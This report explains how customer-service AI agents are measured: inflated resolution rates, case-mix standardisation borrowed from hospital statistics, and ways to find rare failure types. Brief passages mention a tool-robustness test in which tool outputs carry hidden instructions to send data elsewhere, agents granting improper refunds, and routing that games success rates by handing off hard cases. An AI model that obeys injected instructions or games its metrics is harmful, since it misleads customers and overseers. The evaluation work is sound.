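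Intercom's resolution rate also leaves out conversations in which Fin had no chance to solve the problem, such as those on topics that the company using Fin has told it to pass to staff. This is a fair way to judge Fin, but Fin can have a rate of 67% without solving two-thirds of all conversations. If Fin had a chance in 75% of a company's conversations and solved 67% of those, it solved about 50% of all its conversations. Intercom publishes a formula for this lower figure, which it calls the automation rate.

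Resolution rates sometimes credit an AI agent with work that human staff did. In the same thread, the Intercom user bosbeest complained that Intercom counted assumed resolutions even when staff had spotted and corrected Fin's wrong answers before the customer could ask for a person. Bosbeest raised the matter again in 2025 in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, and Intercom confirmed that a reply from staff doesn't cancel a resolution unless the customer asks for more help.

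Under Zendesk's earlier rules, some automatic replies counted as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff wrote anything for 72 hours. A customer still waiting for an overworked support team to reply could therefore count as a success. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one user reported checking 100 tickets and finding that about 30% were not really auto-resolved. The user said staff may take longer than 72 hours to reply in peak seasons.

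Companies have long made the same favorable assumption about conversations handled by human staff. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied customers who send a message while waiting in a queue and leave before a worker replies. Timestamps alone can't distinguish them from customers who read the reply and left without responding. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations were ambiguous in this way (range 3% to 70%). At a US telecommunications company, the researchers used the conversation text to separate the two groups and estimated that 12.6% of all conversations were silent abandonments, which made up 71.3% of the company's abandonments.

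As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company counts customers as served when it is unclear whether they were. An old resolution rate for human staff may therefore be too high, which would make a new agent look worse by comparison. When an agent replies at once, few customers leave while waiting, so those who leave silently mostly do so after an answer, and the vendor's rule determines how they are counted.

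### When the clock stops

Resolution time can fall without anyone getting faster service. Suppose seven cases take 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 15 and 30 minutes. The mean is 8.7 minutes and the median is 4. If the two longest cases drop out of the data, because the customers give up or the agent hands the cases to staff whose work the company reports separately, the mean falls to 3.2 minutes and the median to 3. The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but it still falls when mostly slow cases disappear.

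The two cases might instead stay in the figures, with the clock stopping at the handover. If the handover comes after five minutes, the mean is 3.7 minutes. The customers may wait another hour for a person, but the agent's resolution time won't include that wait.

In Microsoft's analytics, a session ends when the AI agent transfers the conversation, whether or not a person picks it up, and the reported duration covers only the conversation with the agent. Alibaba timed the whole chat, including the part after a worker took over. Escalated chats therefore appeared longer than ordinary ones at Alibaba, though they might have looked shorter under Microsoft's method. A fall in reported time such as Klarna's, from 11 minutes to 2, is hard to interpret without knowing which method the company used before and after.

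Abandonment can also shorten the wait for callers who stay on the line. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites an earlier result for a busy call centre, where abandonment by 3.1% of callers cut the average wait from 8.8 seconds to 3.7. A manager who saw only the average would not know that the improvement came from callers giving up.

### Checking whether the customer got help

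Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calls satisfaction and handling time "trailing signals" that don't show whether an agent is competent. Better checks look at what happened after the conversation or at what the agent actually did.

Alibaba measured repeat contact over seven days. Intercom offers periods of 24, 48 and 72 hours, which are too short to catch problems with a refund that takes a week to arrive. Intercom's rate also counts only returns that follow a resolution and divides them by all conversations. If a customer abandons one conversation and starts another, the second doesn't count as a repeat contact.

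Customers often come back through another channel. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked Intercom's users whether any of them had compared Fin's resolutions with their email and phone records. Nobody in the thread shared a rate, but one participant explained how to calculate it. A company exports the resolved conversations and the contacts from every other channel, matches them by customer, and flags anyone who returned within 72 hours or seven days. Someone then reads a sample, because some of those customers will have returned with a new problem. Another participant, whose company had about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions in several audits. Several others, including evidueMaker, were developing or considering products for this kind of checking, so they stood to gain if the problem was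 large.

The repeat contact rate misses customers who give up for good and those who don't know the answer was wrong. A low rate is therefore most convincing for problems customers can't ignore, such as a locked account.

A company can check what an agent says against its own records. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the company can look for the payment. A participant in the same thread suggested flagging every resolved conversation in which the agent was supposed to do something but the billing record hadn't changed. This would catch the woman's unpaused bill on the first day, whatever rating she gave.

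The check works only for promises that leave a record when they are kept. It would not catch an agent that gave bad advice about a contract, or one that wrongly refused a refund and so never promised a payment. Even when the records show a payment, the agent could still have sent the wrong amount or paid the wrong person.

Reviewers can audit a random sample of transcripts, including those where the customer gave no feedback, and judge whether each answer was correct. They need access to the customer's account and the current rules, because a confident wrong answer reads much like a right one. A random sample will also contain few cases of any rare failure, and a transcript usually ends before the outcome. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 exchanges in which people asked an AI system for help with a purchase. In 49 of them the user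 wrote nothing further on the subject, and none of the 67 showed whether the person bought anything.

Because reading conversations is slow, companies increasingly use language models to grade them. The models can read every conversation, but they may repeat the mistake of treating silence as success. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a grading guide for contact-centre calls. For one question, the model is told to answer "yes" if the customer had a positive or neutral experience, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end. A call in which the customer quietly gave up would pass. Microsoft's grader checks whether a sample of answers are complete, relevant and based on the company's sources. An answer copied from an outdated help page could do well on all three.

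It is also hard to tell how accurate a grader is on the conversations that matter most. Developers usually test it against customer ratings, which come only from people who answered the survey. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, those ratings were mostly at the top of the scale, so the estimates were least stable for unhappy customers.

Even an accurate grader raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of conversations, and a grader catches 80% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 160 real failures and 490 good conversations, and miss 40 failures. The company would see a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. People can check the flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, but they will find missed failures only if they also read a random sample of the conversations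 the grader passed.

**Percentiles by case type.** The 95th percentile of resolution time is the time within which 95% of cases finish. It shows slow service better than a mean does, but it can still hide delays in a rare case type. If the 1% of cases that are urgent take four hours and all others take less than ten minutes, the overall 95th percentile is under ten minutes. The company would have to calculate the percentile for urgent cases alone to see the delay. With only 20 urgent cases, though, the result would depend almost entirely on the slowest one or two.

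Handling-time percentiles also leave out cases that never finish, unless the company decides how to count them. Suppose 100 customers report a stolen card. The agent solves 40 cases within ten minutes, and the other 60 customers either give up or wait a day for a person. Every percentile calculated from the agent's solved cases would be ten minutes or less, even though only 40% of all the customers had their problem solved within an hour of their first message.

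## Comparing an agent with human staff when they handle different cases

A company could record every failure correctly and still compare its agent with its staff unfairly, because the two usually handle different cases. Routing rules send standard questions to the agent and most other cases to people. People also get the cases that the agent tried and failed to solve.

In the earlier example, the agent and the staff handled the same mix of cases, and the agent failed on 6.35% of them while the staff failed on 6.58%. Now suppose the company gets 9,000 cases a month with the same overall mix, but the agent handles two-thirds of them, nearly all routine. The agent's and the staff's failure rates for each case type are unchanged.

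| Case type | Agent's cases | Staff's cases | Agent fails | Staff fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5,820 (97%) | 2,280 (76%) | 5% | 6% |
| Complicated | 180 (3%) | 630 (21%) | 15% | 12% |
| Urgent | 0 | 90 (3%) | No data | 10% |
| All cases | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The agent's overall failure rate is 2.1 percentage points lower than the staff's, but 1.2 points of that gap, more than half, come from differences in the mix of cases they handled. If staff had handled the agent's mix, they would have failed on 0.97 × 6% + 0.03 × 12%, or 6.2%, of cases. The agent's lead on comparable cases is therefore only 0.9 points.

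The company can't calculate the agent's failure rate across all 9,000 cases, because the agent handled no urgent ones. Routine and complicated cases would contribute 5.85 percentage points, and urgent cases could add between 0 and 1, so the total would be between 5.85% and 6.85%. The staff's rate of 6.58% lies inside that range, so the company can't tell from the month's records whether the agent or the staff would do better across all the cases.

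Escalated cases can distort the comparison further. Suppose the agent passes 500 of its 6,000 cases to people, who fail to solve 100 of them. If the company counts each case under whoever received it first, those 100 are among the agent's 318 failures. If it counts each case under whoever finished it, the agent's failure rate drops to 4.0% (218 of 5,500) and the staff's rises to 9.2% (322 of 3,500). The gap grows from 2.1 points to 5.2, although customers got the same service. But counting by first recipient credits the agent with the 400 escalated cases that people solved. A company therefore needs to show escalated cases separately, whichever rule it uses.

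### Simpson's paradox

A difference in case mix can even reverse a comparison, so that one option does better in every group but worse in the total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) illustrates it with a well-known comparison of open surgery for kidney stones and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. The table shows how often each treatment succeeded.

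| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large or multiple | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the puncture for both small and large stones, but a lower one overall. Doctors had used the puncture for 76% of the patients with small stones, which are easier to remove, and open surgery for 77% of those with large stones, so the puncture's overall rate came mostly from easy cases.

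An AI agent that gets the standard questions benefits from having easier cases, as the puncture did. If the agent in the example failed 7% of routine cases instead of 5%, it would be worse than staff at both types of case. Its overall failure rate would be 7.2%, still slightly lower than the staff's 7.4%.

### Direct and indirect standardisation

Standardisation recalculates results as if the parties had handled the same case mix. Direct standardisation takes the same weighted average as before, with each party's own failure rates *f*, but uses the shares *s* of one shared mix for both:

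D = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Of the 700 kidney patients, 51% had small stones. If both treatments had been given to that mix of patients, open surgery would have succeeded in 83.3% of cases and the puncture in 77.9%. Open surgery also has the higher success rate for each kind of stone.

Indirect standardisation keeps each party's own mix and asks how many failures a reference group would have had with the same cases. With *w* for the party's own shares and *r* for the reference group's failure rates, the result is the ratio of observed to expected failures:

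O/E = (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)

With staff as the reference group, the agent's ratio is 5.30/6.18, or 0.86. The agent failed 14% fewer customers than staff would have in the same cases. This comparison of the agent with staff is fair because both figures are based on the agent's mix of cases.

Two such ratios may not be comparable. Suppose a second company buys the same agent and has equally good staff, but gives the agent half routine and half complicated cases. The agent fails 10% of them and staff would have failed 9%, so the ratio is 1.11. A buyer who compared the two ratios would wrongly think the second company had the worse agent. The ratios differ because the agent is better than staff at one type of case and worse at the other, and the two companies give it different mixes of cases.

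*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives a starker example. At each of two hospitals, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die, compared with 6% and 2% nationally. Urgent patients make up 20% of admissions at the first hospital and 80% at the second. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected from national rates, the first hospital scores 136 and the second 61, although patients of the same urgency have the same chance of dying at either.

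Direct standardisation avoids this problem but needs a failure rate for every case type. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) shows what can happen when one is missing. In its example, a hospital is 20% worse than its rival for both adults and elderly patients, and admits no children. If an analyst leaves children out of the first hospital's sum, its standardised death rate is 12%, against 15% for the rival, so it looks 20% better. If the analyst instead rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the hospital looks about 7% worse, which still understates the difference. Empty groups are common when a model uses many patient characteristics. In the paper's data on 146 English hospitals, there were more than 5,000 possible combinations of characteristics, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients.

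One proposed alternative is to group patients by predicted risk. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying, then the analyst sorts patients into about ten risk groups and applies direct standardisation to those groups. An old patient having planned surgery may be in the same group as a young emergency patient, so fewer groups are empty. Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method.

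This works less well for an AI agent, because cases that are equally hard for people can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Staff fail about as often on complicated cases (12%) as on urgent ones (10%), so a risk model would probably put the two in one group. Applying the agent's 15% failure rate on complicated cases to urgent ones, where its rate is unknown, would give an estimated failure rate of 6.0% on the full mix. The true figure was 6.35% in the original example, where the agent failed half of the urgent cases.

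Indirect ratios often don't mislead much when they are used to compare hospitals. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the scores of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. No score changed by more than 5.5%, and the same 22 hospitals stood out as unusually good or bad. But the hospitals in the study all treated both urgent and non-urgent patients, with urgent shares from 38% to 76%. Routing rules deliberately separate the work of agents and staff much more sharply, so the Dutch result gives a company using such rules little reason to trust indirect ratios.

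### Heart-surgery reports in New York

New York State has published comparisons of this kind for decades. In 1989 it became the first place in the United States to require public reporting of heart-surgery results, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains the method. Hospitals send in about 40 characteristics of each patient, and a model uses the important ones to predict each patient's chance of dying. The average prediction is the hospital's expected death rate. The department then calculates

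adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

In 2015, 8 of 255 bypass patients (3.1%) died at Maimonides Medical Center, and 1 of 80 (1.3%) died at Arnot Ogden Medical Center. Maimonides had much sicker patients, with an expected death rate of 2.28% against 0.82%. After adjustment for this difference, Arnot Ogden had the higher rate, at 2.4% against 2.1%. But its 95% interval, the range that chance could plausibly explain, ran from 0.03% to 13%. One more death would have doubled Arnot Ogden's rate, and one fewer would have made it zero.

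The department describes the adjusted rate as its best estimate of how a hospital would have done with the statewide mix of patients. Strictly, that describes direct standardisation, but the department's formula multiplies the ratio from indirect standardisation by a constant. The two methods give the same result only if a hospital is better or worse than the state by the same proportion at every level of risk.

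Some of the department's rules would suit an AI agent. The department counts deaths within 30 days of surgery even if the patient has gone home, partly because hospital stays have been getting shorter. Counting only deaths in hospital would have given a bypass death rate of 1.26% in 2015 instead of 1.56%. The equivalent for an agent is to keep tracking a case after the chat closes.

Rankings tempt readers to treat small differences as real. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes a common alternative, the funnel plot, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in place of league tables. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* puts the ratio of observed to expected events on one axis and its precision on the other. Limits around the target show how far a provider could stray by chance, and they narrow as precision grows. For a simple proportion, *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance*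 sets them at

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the overall rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% limits. If the overall failure rate is 6%, a team with 100 cases could have a rate anywhere between 1.3% and 10.7% without standing out. A team with 10,000 cases would have to stay between 5.5% and 6.5%.

An agent handles so many cases that such narrow limits would flag trivial differences. Even among the Dutch hospitals, 22 of 61 fell outside the 95% limits, when chance alone would put about three there. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes wider limits that allow for some ordinary variation between providers. A company could use these to compare an agent's results across countries or product lines, as long as it kept in mind that each ratio reflects that country's or product line's own mix of cases.

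### When adjustment misleads

Adjustment relies on labels meaning the same thing everywhere. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled "stroke" and the other "syncope", the medical term for fainting. The model will predict that the second patient survives. If both die, the hospital that used "syncope" looks worse, and the adjustment has made the comparison less fair than the raw figures. Researchers call the assumption behind such adjustment the constant risk fallacy. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* cites British findings that differences in coding and admission practices, rather than in care, could explain some of the variation between hospitals.

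This objection applies equally to AI agents, because an agent's software often labels its own conversations. The misunderstanding that makes an agent fail a case can therefore also put that case in the wrong category. Suppose 60 customers with stolen cards reach the agent by mistake, and it treats them all as having billing questions and fails half of them. Its failure rate for "routine" cases rises from 5.0% to 5.5%, and its record still contains no urgent cases.

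The best solution is to use information that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *Index Blood Tests* uses a model based on blood results, which don't depend on the diagnosis a doctor records. A company can run the same classifier on every customer's first message before routing the case, and have people check a sample of the labels. New York's health department similarly reviews samples of medical records, and requires hospitals to correct their data if it finds significant coding problems.

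Differences that nobody recorded remain even with better labels. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for researchers who study joint replacements, warns that registries usually hold only a few of the factors that affect the outcome, so some distortion probably remains after adjustment. In the example, the routing software sent 180 complicated cases to the agent and 630 to people, and the agent probably got the easier ones. If so, its 15% failure rate makes it look better than it is.

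A recent study of AI coding agents is a warning against adjusting for only one factor. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 software changes proposed by five agents. For four of the five, projects accepted changes that listed a co-author, usually a person, more often than changes that did not. Across all five agents combined, however, projects accepted 54% of co-authored changes and 80% of the others. The combined figures make human help look harmful because the agents differed greatly in how often they listed co-authors and how often projects accepted their work.

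The new result also largely disappeared in narrower comparisons. For the agent Devin, the advantage of co-authored changes shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6 when Yu and colleagues compared changes within the same projects. For GitHub's Copilot, the advantage within projects was still 36 points, but it fell to about 5, which was not statistically significant, when they excluded changes made in a single step, many of which were unfinished drafts. Only 38 of Copilot's remaining changes had no co-author, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

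### Avoiding difficult cases

Public reports can also change which patients get treated. In *Is More Information Better?* (2002), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used national Medicare data to study the heart-surgery reports in New York and Pennsylvania. They found that providers began selecting patients, and that the reports increased the use of resources and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. The incentive to avoid patients is strongest if the risk model underestimates the danger in the hardest cases. A cardiologist who accepts such patients may then look incompetent and become anxious to avoid them, as *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* points out.

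Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, are an obvious group to avoid when outcomes are publicly reported. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that in states with public reporting, these patients were less likely to get devices that help the heart pump and more likely to die in hospital. Among those who had had a heart attack, though, deaths did not differ significantly. The states may also differ in ways other than reporting.

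Some evidence also supports public reporting. Dranove and colleagues also found that patients were better matched with hospitals. A larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, may be better equipped for them. The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* describes research by Chou and colleagues, who found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by roughly 5–10% in more competitive markets when results went online. In a 2026 literature review, Leivaditis and colleagues report modest improvements in some outcomes but also continuing signs of risk-averse decisions.

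The people who write an AI agent's routing rules have targets, and a vendor can raise its agent's success rate by having it hand over anything difficult. This is less harmful than surgeons refusing difficult patients, because a patient whom every surgeon refuses may get no operation, while a customer whom the agent passes on usually reaches a person. The handover is appropriate if staff are better at that type of case, much like sending a sick patient to a teaching hospital. It becomes harmful when the company has cut its staff so far that the customer waits for hours. A target for the share of cases the agent finishes alone creates the opposite risk, because it rewards keeping cases that the agent should pass on.

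Since 2006, New York has excluded patients in cardiogenic shock from its published results, because surgeons worried about their records might otherwise refuse to operate on them. This removed 610 cases, 1% of the total, in the three years to 2015. The exclusion is reasonable for surgeons, but a company that copied it would delete the urgent 1% of cases in the example, where its agent is most dangerous. The company would do better to report those cases in a separate row and leave them out of any figure that affects someone's pay.

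### Giving both sides the same cases

Standardisation uses the cases that routing gave the agent and the staff. A company can also change the routing, or test the agent on cases it wasn't given.

**Random assignment within case types** gives the fairest comparison. Each case of a given type goes at random to the agent or to a person, so recorded and unrecorded differences between the two groups even out on average. However, staff spend time on cases the agent could have handled for less money. Random assignment also raises an ethical problem, because some customers get the option the company suspects is worse. If the company in the example sent half of its 90 monthly urgent cases to the agent, and the agent failed 50% of them rather than the staff's 10%, about 18 more cases would fail each month. The company should randomise only where it doesn't know which side is better and a mistake is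 easy to repair, or where a person watches each conversation and can step in.

Alibaba randomised workers instead of chats, which kept the agent's influence on staff out of the control group's results. If it had randomised chats among the same workers, the spillover that Wang and colleagues found might have improved the human results in the comparison. But Alibaba gave the agent to every worker the day after the experiment ended, which left no control group for judging later versions.

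After launch, a company can keep comparing the agent with human staff by sending staff a small random share of the agent's cases. Otherwise, it sees human results only on cases that the agent didn't take or gave up on. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the same limitation in systems that learn when to consult an expert, which get human feedback only on the cases they refer to the expert.

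The share of cases diverted to staff should differ by case type. If the company in the example diverted 2% of all the agent's cases, staff would handle about 120 of them a month, but only three or four would be complicated. If it diverted 1% of routine cases and 20% of complicated ones, staff would handle about 94 a month, including 36 complicated ones.

Diverting the agent's cases to staff raises only a mild ethical concern, since these customers get the service everyone used to get, though they may wait longer for it. When staff are busy, each diverted case also delays other people. If a company stops diverting cases at busy times, its human results will come only from quiet hours, when staff probably do better. This method shows how staff would do on the agent's cases, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on the cases staff normally handle.

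**Replaying past cases** can fill that gap without risk to the original customers. The company runs the agent on cases that people have already handled, with its connections to payment systems switched off. A year of urgent cases would give it more than 1,000 to try. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that either make a prediction or leave it to a human expert. If an evaluator knows the right answers and can run the model on the cases it left to the expert, the evaluator can directly compare how the two did on each case.

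A conversation is harder to replay than a prediction because once the agent writes something different from what the employee wrote, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. Replay can reliably test the agent's first response, such as whether it recognises a stolen card and blocks it or calls a person. Testing later responses requires a simulated customer, who may be more patient or clearer than a real one. The main costs are building a safe copy of the company's systems and paying people to judge the answers. The ethical limit is privacy, since customers shared their details to get help, not to test software.

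When replay isn't possible, Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just on either side of the routing threshold. If software gives each case a difficulty score and sends those above 0.7 to people, then cases scoring 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly alike, and a jump in results between them reflects who handled them. This comparison costs nothing and doesn't change the service anyone receives. But it applies only to cases near the threshold, and stolen-card cases usually score far from it.

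### A specimen case-mix report

The report below uses the month from the example, with invented figures for escalation. It lists each case under whoever received it first and counts it as failed if the problem was still unsolved at the end, no matter who was handling it by then. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Case type | First handled by | Cases | Failed | Escalated to people | Failed after escalation |
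|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Agent | 5,820 | 5.0% (4.5–5.6) | 430 | 86 |
| Routine | People | 2,280 | 6.0% (5.1–7.1) | – | – |
| Complicated | Agent | 180 | 15.0% (10.5–20.9) | 70 | 14 |
| Complicated | People | 630 | 12.1% (9.7–14.8) | – | – |
| Urgent | Agent | 0 | No data | No data | No data |
| Urgent | People | 90 | 10.0% (5.4–17.9) | – | – |
| All, own mix | Agent | 6,000 | 5.3% (4.8–5.9) | 500 | 100 |
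| All, own mix | People | 3,000 | 7.4% (6.5–8.4) | – | – |
| All, agent's mix | People | – | 6.2% (5.2–7.1) | – | – |
| All, company's full mix | Agent | – | Cannot be calculated | – | – |

Alongside the comparison, the company should state how it labelled the cases, whether it did so before routing them, how long it followed each one, and which cases it left out and why.

The raw totals look decisive, because chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 2.1 points with this many cases. The comparisons within case types are much less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in routine cases about one time in 13, and a gap as large as the one in complicated cases about one time in three. Splitting results often has this effect. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of agents on each kind of programming task, and only 6 of 64 comparisons were statistically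 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A manager who wants more certainty can wait for more months of data or randomly assign more of the complicated cases to people.

More months of data won't fill the urgent row unless the routing rules change, because the agent currently receives no urgent cases. Its 5.3% therefore includes none, so it isn't evidence that the company can start sending them to the agent.

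## Choosing and finding the case types to report separately

The specimen report has rows for routine, complicated and urgent cases because the example started with those three. A real company has to choose which case types get a row. It can't give one to every problem its customers have, and failures on the types it leaves out will again be hidden in an average. Knowing why agents fail on some rare cases and not on others helps the company choose.

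### Why agents fail on some rare cases

Training repeatedly adjusts a language model to better predict the next word in its training text. A fact that rarely appears in that text causes few adjustments, and later training can overwrite them. The model may then give a common but wrong answer instead of indicating uncertainty. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when given the relevant symptoms. It also cites work showing that models did worse in Indian languages when people typed in Latin letters, as many do online, even if the models seemed to interpret the request correctly.

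A company's own rules are mostly absent from the training text, so the agent has to look them up. Staff have probably corrected the help page for a common question many times, but a rare question may have no page, or two that disagree. Even careful authors contradict themselves. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked τ-Bench Airline, a popular test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found faults in half of its 50 tasks, including nine where the official answer conflicted with the policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

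Requests for exceptions to policy cause a different kind of failure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps asking for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old, but the result shows how a single score can hide a costly weakness. An agent that refused every exception would score perfectly on this measure, but it would also refuse to write off a widow's debt when the policy allows it.

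Unusual requests also tend to need more steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, it completes five steps without a mistake 90% of the time and twenty steps 67% of the time. In practice, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that confused a client with a near-duplicate record in its first step. Every later step worked correctly on the wrong client and passed its own checks, and the problem took several days to surface. Only clients with near-duplicates were at risk. Pandey draws such cases from experience and gives no data on how common they are. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents at work and similarly found that they sometimes substituted a plausible alternative when something they needed was missing.

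### Wrong data without an error message

An agent can also follow every rule and still fail because a tool gave it bad data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested this with five agents and 120 scenarios. Its software records a normal run, then repeats it with one tool response changed, so any new failure comes from that change. To pass, an agent has to notice or report the problem instead of acting on the bad response.

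| What the tool returned | Examples | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| A visible fault | Timeout, refused permission, changed format | 92% |
| Wrong data with no error | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results | 48% |
| An attack | Hidden instructions to send data elsewhere | 92% |

One scenario asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented it as current. The best agent overall passed only 29 of the 40 scenarios in which a tool returned wrong data without an error. On the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 30% to 100%. When the data is outdated, a retry presumably returns the same answer, and passes on those cases stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 whatever fix Mazumder and Lia tried.

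Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and say their findings should count as a hypothesis. The agents included the small 2025 model GPT-4.1 mini, and stronger models may do better. But Pandey says the same thing happens in live systems. In one, a customer profile service began timing out, and the software used old or default values for the missing data. The system then wrongly approved some requests from one group, and its logs showed no failures.

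Silent faults are probably most common among customers whose details changed recently or are stored in two databases, so "account changed in the past week" may be a useful case type, although no customer would describe their problem that way.

### Rare cases that are not hard

A rare question may give an agent no trouble if it has a clear help page and a one-step answer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides some evidence from a study of 5,172 customer service staff, some of whom got suggested replies from an AI system. The two most common topics made up half of all chats, and the top 16 made up more than 90%.

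| Topics | Share of chats | Fall in chat time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The two most common | 50% | about 10% |
| Moderately rare | 15% | 14% |
| Rarest | 10% | 11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think staff already knew how to handle the common topics, while the AI had too few examples of the rarest ones. On moderately rare topics, the AI had enough examples to help individual workers, who had often seen too few cases themselves. When the AI had too little data, it made no suggestion.

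These figures measure only time, not accuracy, and staff could ignore a bad suggestion. An agent working alone on the rarest 10% might do much worse. Still, the benefit did not shrink steadily as topics got rarer, so frequency alone isn't enough to decide which case types to report separately.

### Hidden stratification in X-rays

One example of a missing case type comes from radiology. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. The model's AUC was 0.87, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

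A radiologist then looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The data had no label for drains, so he labeled the test images himself. When the researchers recalculated the results, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The model had apparently learned to use the chest drain as a clue. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how well the model found patients who were already being treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and the model was worst at finding the patients who had not been treated.

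A customer service agent could fail the same way. It might seem good at recognising stolen cards because the bank has already flagged most of the accounts, but miss cases where the customer discovers the theft first. A company that records whether a card was stolen, but not whether the account was already flagged, couldn't see the difference in performance between these two groups.

In a second set of X-rays, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. A third set, of bones and joints, shows again that rarer case types are not necessarily harder. Images with metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76.

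### Naming case types in advance

A company can list its case types before it looks at any results. High stakes are one reason to put a type on the list, and a legal deadline is another. Complaints show what has already gone wrong, though they leave out customers who gave up without complaining. Experienced staff usually know which cases new colleagues get wrong. The causes of failure described above suggest further candidates. A payment company might begin with these:

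| Case type | Why it gets a row | How to recognise it before the agent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | Losses can grow by the minute | First message |
| Death of a customer | Staff may make exceptions to policy | First message |
| Request to delete personal data | Legal deadline | First message |
| Refund of an order paid in two ways | More steps than usual | Order record |
| Account changed in the past week | Tools may return old data | Account record |
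| Hindi written in Latin letters | Little training data | First message |

This approach lets people agree on definitions early and use them from the first day. But the list contains only the case types someone thought of, and a new product or a new kind of fraud can make it out of date.

It also depends on the records containing the right information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, points out that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the data developers have. The missing label for chest drains is an example.

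### Searching for case types

The radiologist found the chest drains by reading through the model's errors, and any company can do the same with its agent's failed conversations. This costs little, but the reader has to notice a pattern, and a case type that accounts for three of 500 failures is easy to miss.

Software can help by grouping similar conversations. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then looks for clusters of similar embeddings. The method in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) splits each chat into separate concerns, because one customer may ask about several things. It then sorts the concerns into seven service areas, such as billing and networking, and looks for clusters within each area.

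*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters the individual steps agents take, including their tool calls. Creating embeddings takes little enough compute to cover millions of steps, and a language model has to read only a small sample of each cluster to name it. Dar warns that clusters can become outdated as agents' behaviour changes.

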